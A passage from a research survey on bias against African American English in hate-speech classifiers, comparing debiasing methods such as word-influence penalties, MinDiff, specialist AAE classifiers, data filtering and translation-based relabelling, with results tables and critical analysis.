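Learning to recognize dialect helped a little when the model had a single task. Learning all five properties together helped more, but adding dialect to those five made the results slightly worse. These results only weakly support the case for dialect awareness. However, the dialect labels came from a second model and many were wrong, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

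To treat in-group use of a slur differently, a classifier has to infer from the text whether the author belongs to the group. The best of these models reached an F1 of 0.235 on that task (last column), which is far too low to rely on when deciding what to delete.

Using dialect as a substitute for the author's race means guessing race from spelling and grammar, which are only weak evidence of it. Black users who post in Standard American English would gain nothing, while White users who copy African American English would be treated more leniently, including when they use a racial slur against a Black person. A moderation system that sorts users by apparent race is also uncomfortable, even if the aim is to help them.

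Awareness of dialect can also work against AAE speakers. Garg and colleagues call telling annotators who wrote a post a "double-edged sword" because it may clear up a misunderstanding or trigger a prejudice. The same is true of classifiers. Hauzenberger and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuned BERT already strongly encodes dialect. Skewed labels in its training data have led it to flag AAE more often.

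Researchers who want the model to take dialect into account therefore have to change more than the encoder. Halevy and colleagues send tweets in African American English to a separate classifier. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used dialect to correct the labels, and found that this worked better than debiasing a model trained on the biased labels.

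Hauzenberger and colleagues let an operator choose whether to hide an attribute once the model is in use. They store the changes that hide it in a separate set of parameters, at most 1 percent of BERT's size, which the operator can add or leave out. In their example, gender should not affect a question about chief executives but may be needed for one about pregnancy.

Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, turned the switch into a dial and tested it on several tasks, including the Founta dataset with dialect. After each layer of the model, a gate multiplies every number v in the vector by

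1 − log<sub>2</sub>(ω + 1) / (1 + e<sup>g</sup>)

where g is a value that the gate computes from the vector. With ω at 0 the multiplier is 1 and nothing changes. With ω at 1 the gate works at full strength, as in training. For slurs, though, a dial only moves the problem. Someone still has to decide which posts need the dialect information, and that depends on who is speaking to whom.

Recent work on larger language models has moved away from erasing dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters are more likely to continue AAE text in SAE than in AAE. The researchers reduced this tendency by adding a "dialect direction" to the models' internal vectors, which is possible only if the models represent dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to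 give the same trait ratings to an AAE tweet and an SAE tweet with the same meaning. This trains the model to judge the two equally without requiring it to discard information about dialect. The method suits pairs such as "finna" and "about to", but not reclaimed slurs, which have no SAE counterpart with the same meaning.

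## Penalty terms and a specialist classifier for AAE

Adversarial training is meant to hide dialect from the whole classifier. Explanation regularisation more narrowly penalises a model for relying on particular words, and MinDiff penalises a gap between two groups' scores. Halevy and colleagues leave the loss unchanged and send AAE tweets to a second classifier. They compared their system with explanation regularisation and MinDiff on the same data.

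### Penalising the influence of listed words

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) wanted to stop BERT from treating group names as signs of hate. Their fine-tuned model had flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa that contained the word "black". They trained a simple word-weighting classifier on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They then picked 25 words that name groups, including "muslim", "gay" and "blacks", from the classifier's strongest predictors of hate.

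To measure how much a word *w* drives a prediction, they mask it and record how far the score falls:

φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here s(x) is the model's score for hate minus its score for not hate, before softmax. The average covers several versions of the post, in which a language model has replaced the words near *w* with plausible alternatives. A high φ therefore means that the word pushes the prediction towards hate in almost any context. Kennedy and colleagues call this measure sampling and occlusion. They add its square to the loss for every listed word in the post:

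L = classification loss + α × Σ<sub>w</sub> φ(w)²

Suppose "ass" is on the list, and a classifier gives the tweet "I saw his ass yesterday" a score s of 1, which falls to −3 when "ass" is masked. Leaving out the sampling step, φ is the difference, 4, and with α at 0.1 the penalty is 1.6. If the crowdworkers labelled the tweet offensive and the rest of the sentence keeps its score of −3, the total loss is lowest when φ is about 2.8. With α at 1, it is lowest when φ is about 0.5. Both values put s below zero, so the classifier would treat the tweet as inoffensive despite the crowdworkers' label.

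But the score for the rest of the sentence can change. The sentence is still labelled "offensive", so the model can also lower the loss by treating "saw" or "yesterday" as the evidence. Kennedy and colleagues' list of the most influential words shows some signs of this. After training with the penalty, words such as "poisoned" and "infection" rose in the ranking, which they read as progress towards real features of hate speech. However, "alive" also climbed 1,013 places and "stayed" 5,606, and both ended up in the top 20.

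Garg and colleagues call this problem "bias shift" and measured it in a cruder method. They replaced sensitive words in Waseem and Hovy's tweets with more general ones, so that "muslim" and "woman" both became "being". A bias score for the original words fell from 0.027 to 0, but the score for the replacements rose from 0.002 to 0.016. They suspect that other debiasing methods have the same side effect, which a test limited to the original words would miss.

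Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on Gab posts and, separately, on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They then tested the Gab classifier on 12,500 New York Times texts that contain the listed words and the Stormfront classifier on 5,000, and counted every flagged text as a false positive. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | F1, Gab | FPR on news, Gab model | F1, Stormfront | FPR on news, Stormfront model |
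|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Penalty without sampling, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| Penalty with sampling, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| Penalty with sampling, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

For the Gab model, the strong penalty more than halved the false positives and lowered F1 by about one point, which is within the variation between runs. Deleting the words reduced false positives just as much but lowered F1 by 4.5 points, because classifying a post correctly sometimes depends on which group it attacks. The penalty with sampling makes each pass through the training data take about four times as long.

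The University of Southern California announced the work in a news item by Dawson (2020), *Context Reduces Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection Algorithms*, which opens with the finding that classifiers flag African Americans' tweets more often. But the experiments tested classifiers on text *about* groups, written largely by journalists, and did not test AAE separately.

### Word penalties applied to AAE

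Applying the penalty to dialect requires a list of dialect words. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, started with words that the Blodgett dialect model scores above 60 percent AAE when each is scored alone. From these they took the 50 that most strongly predict a harmful label in the Founta dataset. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with the penalty and tested the model on 20,000 AAE tweets from the Blodgett corpus, which they assumed were all harmless. They checked a subset by hand and found that 93 percent were clearly non-toxic.

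The penalty reduced the share of AAE tweets flagged from 26.4 to 23.3 percent when the classifier was trained on half of the Founta dataset, but increased it from 21.2 to 23.4 percent when the classifier was trained on the Davidson dataset. Jin and colleagues also tried setting the listed words' vectors to zero before fine-tuning on the Davidson dataset, and the classifier then flagged 37.6 percent of AAE tweets.

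Bias shift would explain the Davidson results. Nearly all the AAE tweets in that dataset are labeled toxic, so a classifier that can't use the 50 listed words will rely on other AAE words that predict the label almost as well. Those words are likely to be milder and more common in everyday tweets. Chuang and colleagues' baseline, which deleted listed words from the Founta dataset, also increased false positives on AAE.

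More recent work has tested such penalties widely, though not on dialect. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained models on online comments and penalised the influence of words for race, gender and religion, measuring that influence in several ways. They chose α by its combined effect on accuracy and fairness, whereas an earlier study that reported worse results had chosen it by accuracy alone. The penalties consistently narrowed gaps in false negative rates, with little or no loss of accuracy in most cases.

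These results provide little evidence about the error that matters most for AAE. On one of the two datasets, ordinary BERT's false positive rates for comments mentioning Black and white people differed by only half a percentage point, which left little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues also excluded comments that referred to a group with a slur, because a slur can be fair evidence of toxicity. That is sensible for comments about a group, but it removes the reclaimed words that cause much of the difficulty in classifying AAE.

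The penalty might also only hide the bias, making the listed words look unimportant while the predictions stay unfair. To test this, Wang and colleagues swapped the group named in a comment, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared this with the measured influence of the group's name. In models trained with a penalty, measures based on masking words still identified the biased predictions. Measures based on attention, the weights a model uses to combine words, became much less reliable, especially when the penalty had used attention. Testing for unfairness directly on validation data was better at identifying the fairest model than any measure of word influence. Someone who uses a word penalty on AAE should therefore judge it by false positives and not by how unimportant the listed words have become.

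### MinDiff

Fifty words can't cover a dialect. MinDiff needs no word list, only a group label for some of the training examples, and it doesn't need one for new text. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, describe the method, which they developed at Google. Applied to dialect, the loss is

L = classification loss + λ × MMD(scores of harmless AAE tweets, scores of harmless SAE tweets)

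The scores are predicted probabilities of toxicity. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two sets of numbers are. For *m* scores a<sub>i</sub> from one group and *n* scores b<sub>j</sub> from the other, it is

MMD = (1/m²) Σ k(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>) − (2/mn) Σ k(a<sub>i</sub>, b<sub>j</sub>) + (1/n²) Σ k(b<sub>i</sub>, b<sub>j</sub>)

where each sum runs over all pairs and k measures how similar two scores are:

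k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / l²)

Prost and colleagues set *l* at 0.1. Identical scores have a similarity of 1, scores 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.37, and scores 0.3 apart have almost none. If each group has one tweet, and the two tweets score 0.2 and 0.3, MMD is 1 − 2 × 0.37 + 1 = 1.26. It would be zero only if the two scores were equal. With many tweets per group, MMD is zero when both groups' scores have the same distribution. Any cut-off then gives the two groups the same false positive rate, which is equality of opportunity.

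An earlier version of MinDiff penalised the correlation between group and score. Prost and colleagues compared it with the MMD penalty on census records of about 40,000 people, predicting who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. An ordinary network was 84.5 percent accurate, with a gap of 12 points between men's and women's false positive rates. The MMD penalty could bring the gap below 1 point with accuracy still above 83 percent. The correlation penalty never brought it below 2 points, and at high settings accuracy fell to 65 percent. In an unnamed production system, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, and performance on the main task was unaffected.

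Other researchers have adapted the penalty to other fairness standards. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) applies it to positive examples to equalise false negatives. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends it to more than two groups by comparing each with the overall distribution.

The census data has thousands of low earners of each sex to compare, but the training portion of the Founta dataset has only about 160 harmless AAE tweets. Only about one in seven ordinary batches of 64 tweets would contain one. Researchers can add harmless AAE tweets to every batch, but then the same 160 repeat, and BERT can memorise them. Once BERT scores them all near zero, as it does harmless SAE tweets, the penalty disappears, regardless of how BERT scores new AAE tweets.

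### A second classifier for AAE tweets

Halevy and colleagues' ensemble classifies a tweet in up to three steps:

1. A general BERT classifier, fine-tuned on the whole training set, labels the tweet. If it passes the tweet, the process ends there.
2. If it flags the tweet, the Blodgett dialect model estimates the dialect. If the AAE score is below 0.6, the flag stands.
3. If the score is 0.6 or higher, a specialist classifier makes the final decision.

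To build the specialist, the researchers pretrained BERT further on unlabelled AAE tweets from the Blodgett corpus, then fine-tuned it on only the AAE tweets in the training set. They compared the specialist to the primed workers in Sap and colleagues' experiment.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Further pretraining teaches the specialist more about how AAE speakers write, but it still learns which tweets are offensive from the same crowdworkers' labels as the general classifier. For the Davidson dataset, it trains on about 3,900 AAE tweets, only about 80 of them labelled harmless, so flagging every tweet would match 98 percent of the labels. Halevy and colleagues did not report results for a specialist without the extra pretraining, which would have shown whether knowledge of the dialect helps.

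Even so, the design has an advantage over methods that try to make a classifier ignore dialect, because the specialist can learn that a word is friendly in AAE while the general classifier still flags it elsewhere. Garg and colleagues criticise work on racial bias for assuming that the same words deserve the same label whoever writes them. The drawback is that people who imitate AAE benefit too, as with other uses of dialect as a stand-in for race. Garg and colleagues point out that trolls and extremists do adopt other groups' terms to mock those groups.

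The specialist only handles tweets that the general classifier has flagged, so it can remove flags from AAE tweets but never add any. The ensemble therefore can't have more false positives on AAE than the general classifier alone, and it can't miss fewer toxic AAE tweets. Because a lower false positive rate partly follows from this design, the useful test is how many correct flags the specialist removes along with the wrong ones.

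### Results on four collections

Halevy and colleagues tested the methods on the Davidson and Founta datasets and on two merged collections. The merged toxic collection has 134,457 tweets and combines the Davidson, Founta and Golbeck datasets with the racist and sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy. The merged hate collection has 123,886 tweets, leaves out the Golbeck dataset and counts only hate, racism and sexism as positive. The table gives each model's average results over training runs with ten random seeds.

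| Collection | Model | F1 | FPR, AAE | FNR, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Plain BERT | 0.979 | 30.8% | 0.2% |
| Davidson | MinDiff | 0.936 | 74.6% | 0.3% |
| Davidson | Ensemble | 0.978 | 26.2% | 0.4% |
| Founta | Plain BERT | 0.896 | 22.9% | 0.1% |
| Founta | MinDiff | 0.429 | 8.2% | 52.6% |
| Founta | Ensemble | 0.896 | 18.3% | 1.6% |
| Merged toxic | Plain BERT | 0.890 | 30.0% | 0.8% |
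| Merged toxic | MinDiff | 0.227 | 36.2% | 63.7% |
| Merged toxic | Ensemble | 0.887 | 27.7% | 1.6% |
| Merged hate | Plain BERT | 0.522 | 3.5% | 52.4% |
| Merged hate | MinDiff | 0.079 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Merged hate | Ensemble | 0.516 | 0.8% | 79.5% |

On the Founta dataset, the ensemble's false positive rate for AAE is 4.6 points lower than plain BERT's at the same F1. But the test set has only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the difference is less than one tweet. The ensemble still flags AAE tweets 3.2 times as often as SAE tweets, which is also the ratio in the crowdworkers' labels. On the Davidson dataset, the ratio falls only from 1.23 to 1.22.

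The ensemble uses only its general classifier for SAE tweets, yet its false positive rate for them on the Davidson dataset was 12.1 percent, compared with 10.8 percent for plain BERT. This difference must come from chance variation between training runs, since the general classifier was trained separately from plain BERT.

MinDiff's results varied so much between runs that its averages don't describe any actual classifier. On the Founta dataset, its mean F1 was 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.45, which is consistent with five runs with an F1 of about 0.86 and five that flagged nothing. The false negative rates fit the same split. In that case, the runs that worked would have had a false positive rate of about 16 percent for AAE, lower than plain BERT's, and about 7 percent for SAE, higher than plain BERT's. Halevy and colleagues likewise conclude that MinDiff balanced the groups' error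 rates mostly by treating SAE tweets worse.

On the merged hate collection, the error rates suggest that the MinDiff classifier flagged every tweet in six runs and none in the other four. The paper also reports 93 percent accuracy for all ten runs, which is possible only if the classifier flagged almost nothing. Some of these figures must be wrong, but the classifier was useless either way. The researchers tried λ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and a much smaller weight might have worked better. The result shows that MinDiff is hard to use with so few harmless AAE tweets, but it doesn't rule out using MinDiff for dialect.

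Explanation regularisation was stable but had no consistent effect. The version with sampling lowered the false positive rate for AAE on the Davidson dataset from 30.8 to 24.6 percent, and the version without sampling lowered it on the Founta dataset from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. Each change amounts to less than one tweet. On the merged toxic collection, the rate rose to 31.9 percent with sampling and 39.2 percent without. On the merged hate collection, F1 fell from 0.52 to about 0.39 with either version, a much larger loss than Kennedy and colleagues found on Gab.

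### More missed hate speech

The ensemble had its clearest effect on the merged hate collection, where it missed 80 percent of hateful AAE tweets, compared with 52 percent for plain BERT. The test portion should contain about 49 hateful AAE tweets and 560 other AAE tweets, which would mean the ensemble wrongly flagged about 15 fewer AAE tweets than BERT but missed about 13 more hateful ones. The share of hateful SAE tweets missed hardly changed (53 and 55 percent).

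The ensemble flagged AAE tweets as hate less than half as often as SAE tweets, although the crowdworkers had labelled similar shares of both as hate. Halevy and colleagues acknowledge that this is a bias in favour of AAE. The ensemble missed 68 percent of hateful AAE tweets, and 96 percent with the stricter dialect cut-off of 0.8, but that comparison seems to use only five hateful tweets.

Their general defence is that extra misses may correct wrong labels, which is plausible for the hate collection. By their counts, more than half of its hateful AAE tweets come from the Founta dataset, where the "hateful" label depends heavily on the word "n\*gga". If the specialist learned not to flag friendly uses of the word, many of the 13 extra misses could be corrections.

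The supporting error analysis covers only 17 tweets from a single run and appears to come from a different collection. It contains 10 misses, close to the number implied by the ensemble's error rate on the merged toxic collection. On the merged hate collection, the ensemble would have missed about 39 AAE tweets. The analysis therefore probably includes none of the hate-speech misses that most need checking, though someone who knows the dialect could read all 39 in an afternoon.

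The 17 tweets also show that the specialist classifier still makes the mistakes it was built to avoid. It flagged "Yea all these bad ass bey bey kids ride bikes over here" and another tweet in which a form of "n\*gga" means "guys".

### Whether debiasing survives further fine-tuning

All these methods have to be repeated for every new dataset, and most need dialect labels or a word list. It would be much easier if one team could debias a model and publish it for others to fine-tune as usual. To test this idea, Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with either the word penalty or adversarial training. They then replaced the final classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset without debiasing.

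For AAE, the first dataset was Founta and the second was Davidson. The table gives the share of the 20,000 AAE tweets that each final model flagged, averaged over three runs.

| Training before the Davidson dataset | Training on the Davidson dataset | AAE tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 21.2% |
| None | Word penalty | 23.4% |
| None | Adversarial | 22.5% |
| Founta, ordinary | Ordinary | 21.0% |
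| Founta, word penalty | Ordinary | 19.7% |
| Founta, adversarial | Ordinary | 18.8% |
| Founta and Stormfront, ordinary | Ordinary | 18.9% |

Debiasing first on the Founta dataset worked better than debiasing directly on the Davidson dataset, which increased bias. Accuracy on the Davidson test tweets stayed at about 91 percent. Jin and colleagues conclude that the effect of debiasing carries over to the new dataset.

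The last row casts doubt on that conclusion. A model first trained on the Founta dataset and Stormfront posts together, with no debiasing, did as well as the best debiased model, so some or all of the improvement may come from training on more varied data. The gain is also small (2.4 points). Like Xia and colleagues, they give these results only for AAE tweets, so it is unclear whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

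A second experiment, which split the Founta dataset in half, gave mixed results. A model trained only on the second half flagged 26.4 percent of the AAE tweets. Adversarial training on the first half beforehand raised this to 28.9 percent, and the word penalty raised it to 30.7 percent. But when the first stage combined adversarial training on the Founta tweets with a word penalty on Stormfront posts, the final model flagged 23.5 percent, compared with 28.9 percent when the first stage used the same two datasets without debiasing. This is the study's best evidence that debiasing for dialect can persist through further fine-tuning, though Jin and colleagues have no explanation for why the Stormfront posts were needed.

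They also tried to protect the debiased model by freezing its encoder and training only the new classification layer. This backfired on the Davidson dataset, where the model flagged 35.2 percent of the AAE tweets and its accuracy on the test tweets dropped to 83 percent. They suggest that with so little of the model trainable, the classifier relies on simple, misleading clues. They advise anyone who fine-tunes a debiased model to measure its bias again on the new task.

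## Filtering, relabelling and rebuilding the training data

Researchers can change the training data by discarding tweets, correcting labels or adding new examples, whereas word penalties, adversaries and specialist classifiers leave the crowdworkers' labels unchanged. Zhou and colleagues compared several of these changes using RoBERTa and the Founta dataset. They removed the spam class and merged "abusive" and "hateful" into "toxic".

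### Training alongside a bias-only model

One of the methods they tested changes the training and not the data. It is called LMixin, short for "learned mixin", and comes from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), which used it on tasks such as answering questions about a passage. Researchers first train a small model that can use only the suspected bias. In the version for dialect, this model predicts toxicity from a tweet's dialect estimates and never receives its words. They then train RoBERTa on the two models' combined prediction:

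combined probability of class c = p<sub>c</sub> × b<sub>c</sub><sup>g</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> (p<sub>k</sub> × b<sub>k</sub><sup>g</sup>)

Here p is RoBERTa's probability, b is the bias-only model's probability, and g is a non-negative number that RoBERTa computes for each tweet to set how much the bias-only model counts.

Suppose the bias-only model gives an AAE tweet a 90 percent probability of being toxic, RoBERTa gives it 50 percent, and g is 1. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90 percent. If the crowdworkers labelled the tweet toxic, the loss is 0.11 and the upward push on RoBERTa's "toxic" score is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training. If they labelled it harmless, the loss is 2.30 and the downward push is 0.9. RoBERTa therefore learns much less from an AAE tweet whose label fits the pattern than from one whose label breaks it. After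 training, the researchers discard the bias-only model and use RoBERTa alone.

RoBERTa could escape all this by setting g to zero, since the combined probability would then equal its own. To discourage that, the method adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = w × H(softmax(g × log b))

H is entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, and w sets the penalty's strength. In the example, H is 0.69 when g is 0 and 0.33 when g is 1, so ignoring the bias-only model increases the penalty.

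The effect is similar to that of weights based on phrase counts, and it also depends on having enough harmless AAE tweets. A mislabelled tweet still trains RoBERTa to predict "toxic", but less strongly.

### Keeping the difficult examples

The filtering method AFLite removes tweets that are too easy to classify. It converts each tweet into a vector, trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data, and uses each classifier to predict the labels of the tweets it was not trained on. If a tweet is left out of training 20 times and the classifiers get its label right 19 times, its score is 0.95. AFLite deletes the highest-scoring tweets and repeats the process until the dataset is small enough. The idea is that a simple classifier can be right so often only by relying on shortcuts, such as the presence of a swear word.

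To build a data map, researchers train a model once and record the probability it gives to each tweet's label after each pass through the data. A tweet's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. A tweet with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1 is easy. One with 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 is ambiguous because the probabilities vary widely, and one that stays between 0.1 and 0.2 is hard. Zhou and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the easiest third of the tweets, the most ambiguous third and the hardest third. They also tried a third chosen by AFLite and, as a control, a random third.

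The last two columns of the table show how often each classifier flagged tweets by survey participants who had stated their race. Sap and colleagues used the same collection of tweets.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 | FPR, AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.2% | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| LMixin for dialect | not reported | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
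| Random third | 94.1% | 92.2 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite third | 93.9% | 91.9 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 94.3% | 92.5 | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Hard third | 94.5% | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Easy third | 94.0% | 91.9 | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Relabelled tweets | not reported | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

LMixin had little effect. One likely reason is that dialect alone predicts the label only moderately well in this dataset, so the bias-only model is seldom confident enough to change much. A version built on a list of swear words had a larger effect, cutting the false positive rate on tweets containing those words from 64.7 to 43.7 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2 to 89.7 percent. That classifier had learned to discount swearing, which is real evidence of abuse in many tweets.

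AFLite did not change the false positive rate for AAE. Training on the hard third lowered it by 3 points and slightly raised F1. That reduction is about as much as Chuang and colleagues later achieved with three networks and dialect labels. If crowdworkers regularly label harmless AAE tweets as toxic, the model learns this pattern quickly, so the mislabelled tweets count as easy, even though one would expect many labelling mistakes among the hardest tweets. The AAE tweets correctly labelled harmless are exceptions to the pattern and count as hard. Filtering out the easy tweets can therefore remove some wrong labels without anyone identifying them. Training on the easy third should have the opposite effect, and it did produce the most false positives.

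The hard third does less well on flag rates by race. It reduced flags for both groups, but by a larger proportion for white authors, so the ratio between the groups rose from 1.74 to 1.84. Such ratios also move easily. Training on a random third, which corrects nothing, lowered the ratio to 1.60, almost the same as AFLite's 1.59.

### Relabelling tweets after machine translation

The last row of the table comes from a method that changes the labels themselves. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to correct them in three steps:

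1. GPT-3, shown a few sample translations, rewrites an AAE tweet in SAE.
2. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the original dataset labels the SAE version.
3. If the AAE tweet was labelled toxic but its SAE version comes out harmless, the AAE tweet gets the label "harmless".

GPT-3 translated the African American English tweet "That n\*gga needs anger management" as "That guy needs anger management", for example. The original tweet stays in the training data unchanged. The method is an automatic counterpart to telling human annotators about the dialect.

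Zhou and colleagues changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, or 11.5 percent. Three of the researchers read 50 of the changed tweets and on average agreed with 84 percent of the new labels. At that rate about 150 of the 954 new labels would be wrong, though 50 tweets give only a rough estimate. Halevy and colleagues found only 1,265 AAE tweets in the whole Founta dataset, toxic and harmless together, so Zhou and colleagues must have used a much looser rule for what counts as AAE. Their false positive rates are therefore based on far more tweets than Halevy and colleagues', but many of those tweets may contain little of the dialect.

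Relabelling produced the lowest false positive rate for AAE, at 12.7 percent, and the smallest gap between African American and white authors, at 3.7 percentage points compared with 5.4 for ordinary RoBERTa. F1 fell by 0.7 points, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the test tweets still have the crowdworkers' labels, so part of the drop may not be real. They conclude that correcting biased labels works better than debiasing a model trained on them.

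The evidence supports that conclusion only narrowly. On false positives, relabelling does only one point better than the hard third. Its advantage is clearer in the flag rates by race, where it reduced flags for African American authors by 16 percent and for white authors by 4 percent. Most of the bias still remained, perhaps because the method changes few labels. When Sap and colleagues told workers that a tweet was in AAE, the share of tweets they called offensive to anyone fell by 22 percent, about twice the proportion of labels that translation changed.

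### Objections to translating the dialect

Zhou and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and strongly caution against using it in real systems. GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE, and language models sometimes add toxic wording. Zhou and colleagues recommend using sentence pairs written by people, and labels from AAE speakers or experts on the dialect.

Translation has improved since then. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used one of Google's Gemini 3 models to translate 17,479 real AAE tweets into SAE and back again. The round trip scored 0.95 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Three native AAE speakers also judged whether the meaning had survived in 2,000 examples. All three gave the same answer in 91.3 percent of cases, a figure that measures their agreement rather than the share of translations that were correct. The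 researchers also tested whether poor translation explained why language models gave many tweets a different sentiment in AAE and SAE. When they kept only tweets whose predicted sentiment was unchanged by the round trip, 82 to 95 percent of the disagreement remained, which suggests that translation errors were a fairly small problem.

Reclaimed slurs remain a problem even with better translation. SAE has no friendly equivalent of "n\*gga", so a translator must either keep the word or replace it with something like "guy". If the word is kept, the classifier will probably label the SAE version toxic too. If it is replaced, the SAE version will probably be labelled non-toxic, even when the original was an insult. In both cases, the translator decides whether the word was an insult, which the label was supposed to record, without any information about who was speaking.

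The method also treats SAE as the standard. It counts an AAE tweet as harmless only if a classifier trained on the crowdworkers' labels rates a version rewritten in another dialect as acceptable. If that classifier is too strict about swearing in any dialect, it will confirm many of the original mistakes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* makes a related criticism of systems that translate users' AAE into SAE before processing it, arguing that this erases the dialect without reducing the bias against it. Relabelling is milder because the final classifier still trains on the original AAE, but it learns from labels based on SAE speakers' norms.

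### Balancing the Founta dataset

Iftimie and Zinn combined adversarial training with their two balanced versions of the Founta dataset, of which only the second gave both dialects the same mix of labels. They wrote their report in December 2020 but posted it publicly only in 2025. They compared Xia and colleagues' alternating procedure with gradient negation, which trains everything at once on a combined loss. Neither technique reduced the disparity much with the first version. With the second, gradient negation lowered the false positive rate for the abusive class from 10.7 to 8.6 percent on AAE tweets and raised it from 4.9 to 5.9 percent on white-aligned ones. The gap between the dialects fell from 5.8 points to 2.7, but about a third of that improvement came from the increase in false positives on white-aligned tweets. Accuracy on white-aligned tweets also dropped, from 77.2 to 73.6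 percent.

Iftimie and Zinn also compare how often the classifier correctly recognises tweets labelled "normal" in each dialect. The difference was 19.9 points before debiasing, 13.5 with gradient negation and 15.0 with alternating training. (One of the paper's tables swaps the last two figures, but readers can match each to its method using the accuracies listed beside them elsewhere.) They conclude that debiasing depends heavily on how researchers build the training set, and works best when both dialects have the same mix of labels.

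Merging the abusive and hateful classes removed most of the gains. With matched labels, the false positive rate for AAE was 6.2 percent before debiasing, 6.5 percent with alternating training and 6.1 percent with gradient negation. A platform that handles both classes the same way would have gained little or nothing.

They also read samples of the tweets whose predictions had changed. The debiased classifiers newly flagged some AAE tweets in agreement with the crowdworkers' labels, which improves the usual scores. But many of these tweets contained "n\*gga" and did not appear abusive. Balancing the numbers had not corrected the wrong labels, and the classifiers reproduced them more accurately.

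### Adding AAE examples

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested the alternative of adding dialect text to the training data, though for filters that block harmful requests to image generators rather than for hate-speech classifiers. They used GPT-5.4 to translate 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones from Standard American English (SAE) into five dialects, including African American English (AAE). One popular filter, built on DistilBERT, wrongly blocked 15.6 percent of the harmless prompts in SAE and 32.4 percent of their AAE translations.

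They then trained DistilBERT themselves, keeping the training set at roughly 4,150 prompts and varying how many were in SAE. The gap in the table is the average difference in false positive rate between SAE and each of the five dialects, over ten training runs. The numbers of dialect prompts are calculated from the percentages.

| SAE share of training prompts | Dialect prompts | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, balanced batches |
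|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 11.5 points | not possible |
| 99.5% | about 20 | 5.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 99% | about 40 | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 97.5% | about 100 | 0.2 points | 0.0 points |

Every label in the first row was carried over from the SAE version, so crowdworkers' views of the dialects did not affect the labels. A classifier can evidently learn to over-flag a dialect just because its training data contains none of it. Unfamiliar text in general doesn't seem to cause the over-flagging. When Kim and colleagues added random typos to SAE prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the AAE versions did, the existing filter's false positive rate hardly changed. This counts against Ghimire's suggestion that toxic-bert treats any unusual language as toxic.

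About 40 dialect prompts, or eight per dialect, were enough to close the gap. With 20 prompts, results varied greatly between runs, and some classifiers still failed badly. Drawing each batch evenly from the dialects and labels improved the 20-prompt results, but by less than the variation between runs. Adding a loss that prioritises the worst-performing group made almost no further difference.

Bias will be harder to reduce in hate-speech classifiers than in this experiment, where the harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of dangerous requests. The two were easy to tell apart, and most of the trained classifiers were more than 99 percent accurate. The same machine translator also produced both the training and test prompts. Halevy and colleagues found that AAE already makes up 1.4 percent of the Founta dataset, more than the 1 percent that was enough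 in this experiment for five dialects together. Adding more AAE with the same mix of labels would probably increase the bias, so the new examples would have to be mostly harmless.

Machine-written AAE is a doubtful source of these examples. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native speakers rated the realism of one converter's AAE at an average of 7.97 out of 10, compared with 7.62 for an earlier converter. These scores are fairly good for individual sentences, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that AAE generated from SAE understates the effect of real dialect on language models. Language models can also refuse to translate offensive text. Kim and colleagues had to leave out prompts that their model would not translate into all five dialects, and Gemini's safety filter blocked ten of the real AAE tweets. In a hate-speech dataset,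 such refusals would tend to remove tweets with reclaimed slurs, the examples classifiers most need to learn from.

### Labels from the people concerned

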